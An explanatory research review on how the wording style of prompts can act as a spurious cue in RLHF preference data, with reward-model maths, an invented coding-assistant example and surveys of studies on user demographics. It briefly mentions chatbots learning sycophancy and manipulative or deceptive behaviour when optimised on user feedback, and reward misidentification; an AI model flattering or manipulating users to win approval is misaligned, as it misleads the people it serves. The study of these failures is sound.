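# Prompt style as a spurious cue in preference data

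## How a prompt can reveal who is giving the feedback

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train it further, partly on human judgement. People indicate which answers they like, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

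The people who judge a chatbot's answers often also wrote the prompts it was answering. A prompt's wording can then reveal something about the person judging the answer, and training can teach the chatbot to base its behaviour on that clue instead of on what made the answer good.

### From liked answers to a trained chatbot

Preference data are records of which answers people liked, either as choices between two answers or as single ratings such as thumbs up or down. The rater is the person who gives the feedback, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Developers rely on these records because nobody can write a formula for a good story, but most people can pick the better of two. Nathan Lambert makes this point in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and adds that the chosen answer is only better than the other, and both may be wrong.

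Training a chatbot takes far more judgements than raters could supply, so developers first train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and one answer as input and outputs a single number, the score. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers to it, and r(x, y) for the score. Then

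P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between the two scores determines the probability that a rater picks the first answer. This probability is 50% for a gap of 0, about 73% for a gap of 1, and about 88% for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.1 when it trails by 2.

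*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs), and the data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Raters do not supply the reward in that stage, so the chatbot learns any mistaken pattern in the scores. The training had such a large effect that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which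 has 175 billion.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, and both answers share the same prompt, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point this out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* and explain that the prompt still matters because it can change which features of an answer raise the score. For example, readers want conciseness more in a summary than in a piece of creative writing. A reward model has to be able to learn such interactions, but that also lets it learn that short answers do well after prompts typed in a certain style. With single ratings, the effect of the prompt alone doesn't cancel out. If one group of users gives a thumbs up more readily than another, the prompt's style can predict the rating whatever the answer contains.

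### Three ways to collect feedback

Some developers pay raters to judge answers to other people's prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface, and about 40 contractors ranked the answers. The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that their guesses could differ from what the customer meant. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations. Three to five raters independently judged the answers to each prompt, producing a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons.

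Other developers pay raters to talk to the chatbot and judge its responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did this for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the widely used HH-RLHF dataset. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The reason for such designs is partly practical, since a conversation of several turns stalls if the person typing has to wait for somebody else to pick the reply. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, nevertheless lists as an open question whether the writer of a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.

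A dataset can mix the two arrangements. Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from Meta described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), used both pre-set opening prompts and ones the raters wrote themselves. Raters wrote every prompt after the opening turn. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, another public dataset, each prompt has exactly one judge, so the data don't show what a different person would have chosen after the same prompt.

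The remaining source is the public, whose feedback is collected in logged interactions. These are stored conversations from a system in use, in which the person who wrote the prompt also gave the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, say companies want to train on this feedback because it is free, reflects the satisfaction and usage they profit from, and could help them tailor answers to each user. The feedback is usually a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Some products instead show two answers side by side, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) warns that users then have no incentive to choose carefully. An attentive user will tend to pick the stronger model's answer, while a casual one may pick at random.

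Researchers also search the user's next message for signs of approval or annoyance. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained this way. It also describes a kind of noise in the data, in which users respond angrily when the chatbot has rightly refused a request. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the content of such messages improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

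Much of this feedback concerns the person more than the answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model judge whether complaints from real conversations should apply to every future user who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should. A typical complaint that should not comes from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of the judgments, so the figure is rough, but around half of the complaints reflected the individual user's needs or tastes.

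### Why the judge has to be the writer

Suppose a coordinator assigns prompts to raters at random. A curt prompt is then as likely to go to a patient rater as to an impatient one, so its wording carries no information about the rater, even if it reveals a lot about the writer. That is, P(rater's type | prompt) = P(rater's type). When raters write their own prompts, as some paid raters do and as users do when they rate their own conversations, this equality fails if different types of people write differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the same contrast between self-written and randomised prompts, and state that, to their knowledge, earlier work on preference learning for AI alignment had not addressed the problem.

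Earlier work makes it plausible that how people write is related to how they judge. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied language-understanding datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models could recognise the most productive writers from their text, and often did poorly on examples from writers absent from the training data. Bai and colleagues conjectured that crowdworkers who wrote well would also judge well, so they assessed workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not measure the quality of their choices.

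Assigning prompts to raters keeps a prompt from revealing its rater only if the assignment ignores who the rater is, and in practice it often doesn't. For HelpSteer3-Preference, programming prompts went to raters with software experience, science prompts to raters with relevant degrees, and non-English prompts to fluent speakers. The raters for the non-English prompts came from a separate vendor and gave more hedged verdicts than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the other prompts may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the non-English prompts were easier. If the first explanation is right, a prompt in Korean predicts a more cautious rater, even though no rater wrote it. Within one pool of raters, though, whether a prompt is polite or curt should still be unrelated to who rates it.

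### Developers and newcomers

A coding assistant might have two groups of users. Experienced developers type prompts like "fix null check in parse fn", with no capital or full stop. Newcomers write "Hello, could you please help me find out why my program stops?" Both groups rate the responses they get, and the developers like a bare block of code while the newcomers like a step-by-step explanation.

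Prompt style is the surface form of a prompt (wording, politeness, length, punctuation, formatting, dialect), as distinct from what it asks for. User types are groups of users who tend to give different feedback, such as developers and newcomers in this example, or generous and harsh raters. Experience with programming is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the prompt and the feedback. Lower-case typing is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the feedback in the training data but does not cause it, since a developer who uses capitals still wants bare code.

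As long as the association holds, the cue is somewhat helpful, since most people who type in lower case get the answer they like. A test on further conversations from the same users would show no problem. But if the company opens the assistant to schoolchildren who type in lower case on their phones and have never written a program, the reward model would still give high scores to bare code after prompts like theirs, and the chatbot would supply it.

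Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate the confounder with medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of technical detail. The clue there is what the prompt asks for, which a chatbot can hardly ignore. Style allows a cleaner test because researchers can write matched prompts, which ask for the same thing in different styles. Any difference in the scores or answers then comes from the style.

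### Two problems that look similar

Reward models have well-documented biases towards certain kinds of answer. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) discusses long answers, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, and *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) adds formatting and the recognisable style of particular chatbots. As with prompt style, a feature is associated with approval in the training data, and the scores mislead once that association no longer holds. But these features are in the answer rather than the prompt. Length bias can arise even when a coordinator assigns every prompt at random, because it needs only raters who tend to choose longer answers. A correction that compares the two answers' length or tone will also miss a cue in the prompt, which is identical for both. Sycophancy is a borderline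 case because agreement depends on what the user has said, but it depends on the opinion in the prompt, not on how the user typed it.

The other related problem is prompt sensitivity, in which a model answers worse when a request is reworded. This can happen even in a model that was never trained on feedback, if its training text contained little of the spelling or dialect used in the prompt. The two problems are easy to confuse because matched prompts expose both, and a difference in answers between two styles does not show which problem caused it. To show that the feedback is the cause, a researcher has to vary the feedback, for example by training one model on data in which style correlates with user type and another on data in which it does not.

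### Four links

For prompt style to do damage as a spurious cue, four things have to be true.

1. Style predicts user type. Developers really do type differently from newcomers, by enough for a model to detect.
2. User types give different feedback. Shown the same answers, the two groups choose differently, or one of them is more generous with its ratings.
3. A trained model uses the cue. Its scores or answers change with the style of the prompt because of the feedback in its training data.
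4. Its behaviour goes wrong when the association changes, as it does for the schoolchildren.

People who write differently may still like the same answers. Even if their preferences differ, the request itself may predict those preferences better than the writing style does, and a reward model may then ignore style. If the model does use style, it may do little harm as long as people who write that way keep wanting the same thing.

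Few studies test more than two of the links, and experiments on the later links tend to set up the earlier ones artificially. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set the strength of the association between prompts and raters' aims themselves, then measure how it affects the reward model. Williams and colleagues use simulated users whose personal traits and feedback they specified in advance. Studies of real users can measure how people write and what they choose, but they rarely reach the later links, where a chatbot trained on the same data is used by a different population.

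## A worked example: learning user type instead of answer quality

Numbers make the mechanism easier to check. All the figures given here for the coding assistant are invented, and no study measured them.

Half of the assistant's users are developers and half are newcomers, and both groups send the same number of prompts. Developers write 90% of their prompts tersely and the rest politely, while newcomers write 10% tersely and the rest politely. After every prompt, the user sees two correct answers, one short and one long, and picks one. Developers pick the short answer 80% of the time, and newcomers pick it 30% of the time. Within each group, prompt style makes no difference to the choice. The company stores the prompt, both answers and the choice, but not whether the user is a developer.

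### From choices to scores

Of every 1,000 prompts, 450 are terse prompts from developers and 50 are terse prompts from newcomers, so developers write 90% of the terse prompts. After a terse prompt, the share of users who pick the short answer is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Among polite prompts the proportions are the other way round, and the share is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be inverted to convert these shares into score gaps. If a share p of users picks the short answer, its score minus the other answer's is ln(p / (1 − p)). A reward model that fits the data well will therefore score the short answer about 1.10 points higher than the other after a terse prompt and about 0.62 points lower after a polite one.

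Training pushes towards this result because it lowers the penalty. A reward model that ignores style can do no better than predict a 55% chance that the short answer is chosen in every comparison, for an average penalty of 0.688 per choice. Using style lowers the penalty to 0.605. Knowing each user's group would lower it to 0.556, so style alone provides a little over 60% of the reduction that knowing the group would.

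The last stage of training then exaggerates the preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the ideal outcome of that stage:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the original. Suppose the short and long answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a common setting. After training, the odds of a short answer to a terse prompt are exp(1.10 / 0.1), or about 59,000 to 1, although users preferred it by only 3 to 1. The chatbot therefore almost always answers terse prompts briefly and polite ones at length.

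This works fairly well for the original users. About 70% of the time, they get the answer they would have picked, compared with 55% if the chatbot gave everybody short answers. It works badly for developers who type politely, who get the wrong answer 80% of the time, and for newcomers who type tersely, who get the wrong answer 70% of the time. Each of these groups accounts for only 5% of prompts, so an average over all users doesn't show how badly they do.

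### The newcomers change how they type

Now the company releases a phone app, and newcomers start to type tersely in 90% of their prompts, just as developers do. Newcomers now write half of all terse prompts. The true share of terse users who want the short answer falls to

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55,

but the reward model still predicts 75%.

Nobody's taste in answers has changed, and a terse newcomer still gets the wrong answer 70% of the time, but terse newcomers now send 45% of all prompts instead of 5%. Newcomers as a whole now get the wrong answer 66% of the time, up from 34%, while developers' results are unchanged. Across all users, the chatbot gives the preferred answer 54% of the time, one percentage point less than if it had never learned about style and always answered briefly.

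The reward model's choice for terse prompts is still right 55% of the time, but the model is too confident in it. Its average penalty on these prompts is now 0.78, higher than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. If newcomers wrote more than 60% of the terse prompts, the long answer would become the majority choice, and the reward model's choice would usually be wrong.

### Why a score for the prompt alone cancels

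It is tempting to describe the problem as a reward model that "likes" terse prompts. With paired comparisons, that description is wrong. Let S be 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, let T be 1 for a terse prompt and 0 for a polite one, and write the score as

r = a·S + b·T + c·S·T.

After a polite prompt, the short answer scores a and the long one scores 0, so a = −0.62. After a terse prompt, the short answer scores a + b + c and the long one scores b. The difference is a + c, which must equal 1.10, so c = 1.72. The score for terseness itself, b, cancels out, so the reward model would fit the data equally well if b were 0, 5 or −40.

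The same holds for any function f(x) of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they differ only by such a function, and prove that equivalent scores imply the same choice probabilities and lead to the same ideal chatbot. The chatbot is the same because, in the formula above, adding f(x) to the score multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, exp(f(x) / β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

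With paired data, then, style can do damage only through c. This rules out little, because the whole effect of style in the coding example is in c, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt's effect is rarely a simple addition to the score.

### Where the cancellation stops

A trained reward model has to output some number, even where its training data don't determine what that number should be. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of rated answers, to measure how much of the variation in reward models' scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. The share was between 34% and 64% for six reward models, but about zero for the human helpfulness ratings of the same answers. The models tended to score answers to some prompts higher than answers to others, which the human raters did not do.

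Surface features of the prompt may explain part of this. In one comparison, all 17 models gave lower scores to answers to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. But the answers to long prompts also differ from the answers to short ones, and much of the gap remained after the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. Rewording each prompt in three ways accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. That is mildly reassuring, although the paraphrases were not designed to vary in politeness or terseness. Wording is also more useful for predicting ratings when a model is trained on users' ratings of their own conversations.

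The offset can also matter during training. Many developers have used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, to train the chatbot against the reward model. PPO keeps a running estimate V(x) of the score the chatbot usually gets on a prompt and reinforces an answer according to r(x, y) − V(x). If polite prompts carry an offset of 2 points and V starts at zero, every answer to a polite prompt at first looks 2 points better than expected, including the bad ones. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that two equivalent reward models can therefore produce different PPO updates. This is compatible with the result of Rafailov and colleagues, which concerns only the ideal end point of training. The extra reinforcement largely averages out over many samples, so the offset is more likely to make training unstable than to create a lasting bias towards polite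 users. Comparing each answer with another answer to the same prompt, as Wu and colleagues propose, removes the offset entirely.

Cancellation also depends on the two answers sharing a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not require. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for comparing answers to different prompts, on the grounds that such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier for raters to tell apart. Wu and colleagues advise against comparing answers directly across prompts, because a reward model trained on same-prompt pairs contains no information about such comparisons. In the coding example, b would not cancel in a comparison between an answer to a terse prompt and an answer to a polite one. It would also remain if a company assembled pairs from its logs by matching a liked answer to one user's prompt with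 a disliked answer to another's.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

The offset remains in single ratings. Suppose the coding assistant now shows one answer at a time and asks for a thumbs up or down. For both groups, half of the answers are good and half are bad. Developers are harsher, giving a thumbs up to 40% of bad answers, while newcomers give one to 80%. Both groups approve good answers 10 percentage points more often, which makes 50% for developers and 90% for newcomers. These figures are invented too.

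With the original typing habits, developers write 90% of terse prompts and 10% of polite ones, which gives these rates of thumbs up:

| | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terse prompt | 44% | 54% |
| Polite prompt | 76% | 86% |

A good answer to a terse prompt gets a thumbs up 54% of the time, while a bad answer to a polite prompt gets one 76% of the time. A model trained to predict the ratings will learn these rates and rank the bad answer well above the good one. The thumbs-up rate rises by 32 points when the prompt is polite instead of terse, but by only 10 when the answer is good instead of bad. Prompt style therefore explains about ten times as much of the variance in ratings as answer quality does.

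The model fits the data correctly, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show why it ends up here. A model that fits ratings directly is penalized whenever its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating, so training pulls the offset towards the raters' averages. Ratings therefore set b, which paired comparisons leave undetermined, to a value that reflects the raters' generosity.

Companies do train such predictors. Meta has one for its character chatbots. *WildReward*, the reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations, also learns from single labels, about 186,000 on a four-point scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Its developers say its scores have the advantage of being comparable across conversations, and they test this by checking how well the scores predict whether a user reacted positively. A model could do well on that test by recognising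 good answers, easily pleased users, or both.

### Where the offset does harm

The offset cancels out again whenever someone compares several answers to the same prompt. For example, a developer might have the chatbot write four answers and show the user the one with the highest score. In each row of the table, the good answer scores higher than the bad one, so this procedure works for both harsh and generous users. It would fail only if style also changed the ranking of the answers, as it does for short and long answers in the first half of the example.

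The predicted ratings cause harm when the company applies a single threshold to all prompts. Say it wants to train its next chatbot on good past answers and keeps everything with a predicted rate above 60%. It keeps every answer to a polite prompt, good or bad, and throws out every answer to a terse one. Half of what it keeps is bad, so the filter does no better than chance, and the new training set contains hardly any conversations with developers. If the company first subtracted the average score for each style (49% for terse prompts and 81% for polite ones), a single threshold could keep exactly the good answers.

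Subtracting averages can lead to worse selections on real data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts with four rated answers each from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, and kept the 30% of answers that each of six reward models scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order of the answers within each prompt, but the average human rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed that information.

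The same thing happened on a set of prompts for which a program checks whether an answer followed the instructions. Subtracting the averages lowered the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points, and generous human ratings can't explain that drop. A prompt's average score evidently carries some real information about quality. In logs of users' own ratings, it would also carry information about the raters, and the score alone gives no way to separate the two.

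The usual tests for reward models would not reveal the problem, because they compare answers to the same prompt, which is a poor guide to how well a model selects answers across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the target was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% correct against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

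Average scores can also mislead a company about where its chatbot needs work. In the invented data, answers to terse prompts average 49% and answers to polite prompts 81%, although their quality is identical. A team that focuses on the worst-scoring prompts will spend its time on developers, and one that discards low-scoring prompts as unusable will lose the developers' prompts. Comparisons between versions are distorted too. If 70% of the prompts are polite for one version and 30% for another, the first will average 71% and the second 59% with no difference in quality, a gap larger than the one between a good answer and a bad one.

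### Training directly on unpaired ratings

Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on thumbs up and thumbs down, making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less so. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) show when this is a fair substitute for paired comparisons. They prove that training a classifier to tell liked from disliked answers also lowers the loss for paired comparisons, provided that both kinds of answer come from the same mix of prompts. They point out that real feedback is likely to break this condition. For example, a chatbot that writes well but codes badly will get thumbs up mostly on writing prompts and thumbs down mostly on coding prompts.

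Harsh and generous users cause the same problem. In the coding example, 62% of the thumbs up come from polite prompts and 73% of the thumbs down come from terse ones. Most terse prompts in the chatbot's training data would come with a thumbs down, even though half of its answers to them were good.

To test how much this matters, Jung and colleagues built training sets in which one kind of task supplied most of the liked answers and another supplied most of the disliked ones. They varied the proportion of prompts that had both a liked and a disliked answer. When only a quarter had both, two methods without a correction produced a chatbot that did worse than the starting model on the task whose training answers were mostly disliked. The researchers deliberately created an imbalance between tasks rather than types of user, but the training procedure works the same way in either case.

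To correct for this, they train a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, how likely a thumbs up is, then multiply the weight of each disliked answer by P(up | x) / P(down | x). In the coding example, a thumbs down after a polite prompt would count about 4.3 times as much (0.81 / 0.19), and one after a terse prompt about 0.96 times as much (0.49 / 0.51). Intuitively, a complaint from someone who rarely complains is more informative. After reweighting, polite prompts make up 62% of both the liked and the disliked answers.

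Without the correction, the classifier's score for an answer is the log-odds of a thumbs up, which is 0.16 for a good answer to a terse prompt and 1.15 for a bad answer to a polite one. The correction subtracts the log-odds for the prompt as a whole, which changes the good answer's score to +0.20 and the bad answer's to −0.30. With the correction, good answers score above zero and bad answers score below zero in both styles.

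Jung and colleagues found that the correction helped with both language models and all three sets of ratings they tried. One model won 13.8% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 without the correction and 16.2% with it. Like subtraction, though, the correction removes any real difference in quality between prompts along with the difference in generosity. It also does not change c, so a chatbot that has learned to give terse newcomers short answers will keep doing so.

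### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more comparisons before the launch of the phone app would not reduce the 20-point error that appears afterward. With 100 comparisons after terse prompts, the estimate of the share who prefer short answers has a typical random error of about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons the random error is about 0.4 points, and with a million it is about 0.04. But the estimate converges on 75%, which is the correct figure for the people who supplied the data.

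Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They split a model's shortfall after a change in conditions into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks as the training data grow, but the shift term stays the same however much data from the old conditions the developer adds. The proof covers simplified models in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each answer is, and it assumes that differences in score stay small.

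They then trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was truly better, while features such as the size of the lobby merely went along with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on new examples of the same kind, 74% of the time once the irrelevant features no longer went along with quality, and 64% of the time when the association was reversed. In a separate test on small neural networks, accuracy under a reversed association stayed at around 25% as the training set grew. (The paper also proposes a remedy that uses pairs of equally good answers.)

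The misleading features in these experiments belonged to the options, not the prompt, so the experiments are evidence about prompt style only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the term S·T in the coding example differs between the short and the long answer whenever the prompt is terse, so during training it acts like any other feature of the answer.

A high score on held-out data also doesn't show that the reward model has learned the right thing. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The models were right on 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons, but robots trained on those rewards still did badly. For example, they succeeded at scratching a person's itch 1% of the time, compared with 97% for robots trained on the true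 reward. In a feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements had approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction, so the robot carried it past the mouth and behind the head.

The robots changed their own conditions by moving into positions that the data had not covered. A chatbot has less control over prompt style because its users decide how to type, so the failure appears only when the users change.

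More users may help in other ways. WildReward compared training sets of equal size and found that those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. Drawing on more people dilutes individual quirks, but not a pattern that runs through the whole user base.

Recording whether each user is a developer would help. A million logged comparisons from the original coding assistant would include 50,000 from newcomers typing tersely, and in 35,000 of these the user picked the long answer. But the log would also include 450,000 comparisons from terse developers, with no way to distinguish the two groups. If the company recorded who was a developer, it could calculate the 80% and the 30% directly from the data. This still requires overlap, the condition that every user type appears with every kind of prompt and answer. If no newcomer had ever typed tersely before the phone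 app, the company would have to assume that terse newcomers want the same answers as polite ones.

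## How prompts and preferences differ between users in real data

In the invented coding example, developers wrote 90% of the terse prompts, and the two groups wanted very different answers. Real groups of users are much harder to tell apart. They ask chatbots about different things and probably phrase their requests somewhat differently, but little research connects either difference to the answers they prefer.

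### Prompts and social class

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant chose a rung on a ten-rung ladder from worst off to best off. The researchers counted the bottom three rungs as lower class, the top three as upper class and the rest as middle class. They also asked each participant for the last ten prompts they had given a chatbot, and collected 6,482 in total.

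| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting, "please" or thanks | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% |
| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% |

Lower-class participants wrote prompts nearly 50% longer than upper-class participants did, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that upper-class users have larger vocabularies and so need fewer words, but their measures of vocabulary diversity showed no significant difference between the groups. Different needs may also explain the gap, since a prompt that includes a draft for editing is longer than a simple question.

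The researchers measured concreteness with a list of 40,000 English words that people had rated from abstract to concrete. The upper class's average score differs significantly from those of the other two classes, but by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Lower-status users used more greetings and thanks on average, but the difference is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference in jargon. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents greetings and thanks as typical of lower-status users.

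The groups differ more visibly in the topics they raise. All three classes asked about money, but lower-class participants asked how to reduce their debt, while upper-class participants asked about cryptocurrency and how long to invest. On work, lower-class participants requested a cover letter for a restaurant job, while upper-class participants asked about leadership strategies. Clusters of prompts about travel destinations and inclusivity appeared only in the upper class.

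Even these differences are modest when measured across all participants. Bassignana and colleagues describe how often participants reported using chatbots, and for which tasks, as strongly associated with class. The associations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not strong. On Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the published figures imply values of about 0.18 for frequency of use and 0.10 for tasks.

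The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. It reached a macro-F1 score of 39, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class. (Macro-F1 measures accuracy on a scale up to 100 and gives each class equal weight.) The prompts therefore contain some information about class, but word counts don't separate style, such as "please", from topic, such as "debt". The score may also be too high, because the classifier could recognise individuals if a random split put the same person's prompts in both the training and test data. Models did recognise individuals in the crowdworker datasets that Geva and colleagues studied. A separate search for words and phrases typical of each class found no significant differences.

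Participants earned a bonus for each additional prompt, which gave them a reason to invent some, and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have had a chatbot write theirs. More importantly for preference data, the survey didn't collect people's opinions of the answers, so it provides evidence only about the first link, from style to user type.

### Who raises which topics

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which other researchers have used to train reward models, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, wrote their own prompts, and scored up to four answers to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something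 controversial.

Kirk and colleagues used a program to sort the opening prompts by meaning. It placed about 70% of them in 22 topics, such as abortion, job search and recipes, and left the rest unsorted. For each topic, the researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much a user's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each changed the chance that a prompt fell in that topic, with the other traits held fixed. The regression also included the type of conversation, because an instruction to be controversial affects the choice of subject.

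Of 638 associations between a demographic group and a topic, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 99% level, where chance would produce about six. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 talked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and less about relationships and job search. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region. Some traits are hard to separate. For example, 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel, so their interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict could reflect nationality, religion or ethnicity.

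These associations are real, but they explain little of the variation in topic. On average, the regressions accounted for 3% of the variance in whether a prompt belonged to a topic, ranging from 0.8% for artificial intelligence to 11% for managing relationships. Those figures include the effect of the instructions, so demographics alone explain even less.

When a topic is rare, a large relative difference between groups can account for only a small share of the variance. Suppose half of all users raise a topic in 3% of their prompts and the other half in 1%. The first group is three times as likely to raise it, yet group membership explains only about 0.5% of the variance. The threefold difference would matter to someone planning a service for each group, even though knowing a user's group barely helps predict whether a given prompt raises the topic.

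Kirk and colleagues also grouped prompts that were nearly identical in meaning. In 84% of these clusters, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as varied in background as a random sample of participants. Fourteen people asked whether God exists in almost the same words, and half of them were religious. Their prompts differed almost only in capitalization and punctuation, which makes them natural matched prompts. But 14 people are too few to show whether those who skip capitals also judge answers differently.

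### Correct guesses and stereotypes

A language model may also guess who is writing without having learned anything from feedback. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models a set of 212 everyday questions, such as how to apply for a business loan, and asked for the writer's gender, race, income, location and education. The set excluded questions with explicit clues. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed for almost every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they mostly chose white, urban, well-off and highly educated, and most also leaned towards male.

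The instructions partly explain the high rates of guessing. They listed only two options for each trait, such as "Male" and "Female", and told the model to pick the best one. When Panda and colleagues added "Unknown" as an option and warned against stereotypes, most of the guesses disappeared. The high rates therefore show how readily models guess when told to, but don't establish that they guess unprompted.

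The researchers also had three models answer each question with no information about the user, then for a man and for a woman. The answer written without user information was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman. This is consistent with a hidden guess that shapes the answer, but the subject of a question could also influence the guess and the answer separately.

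The questions came from a benchmark rather than from identifiable users, so nobody can check whether a guess was right. That matters because a correct inference and a stereotype can produce the same output. If men send 70% of a chatbot's questions about Linux, a 70% estimate that the writer is a man is accurate, although it points to the wrong answer for the women who send the other 30%. The estimate becomes a stereotype when the model treats every such writer as a man, or when the association comes from old text and doesn't hold among the chatbot's users.

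In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) had the language model Kimi K2.6 guess participants' traits from their PRISM conversations, then compared the guesses with what participants had said about themselves. From a single conversation, the model beat always guessing the largest group on only two of seven traits, gender (an F1 score of 58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It did far worse on education (33.0 against 59.7). It guessed the largest groups, such as men and native speakers, too often.

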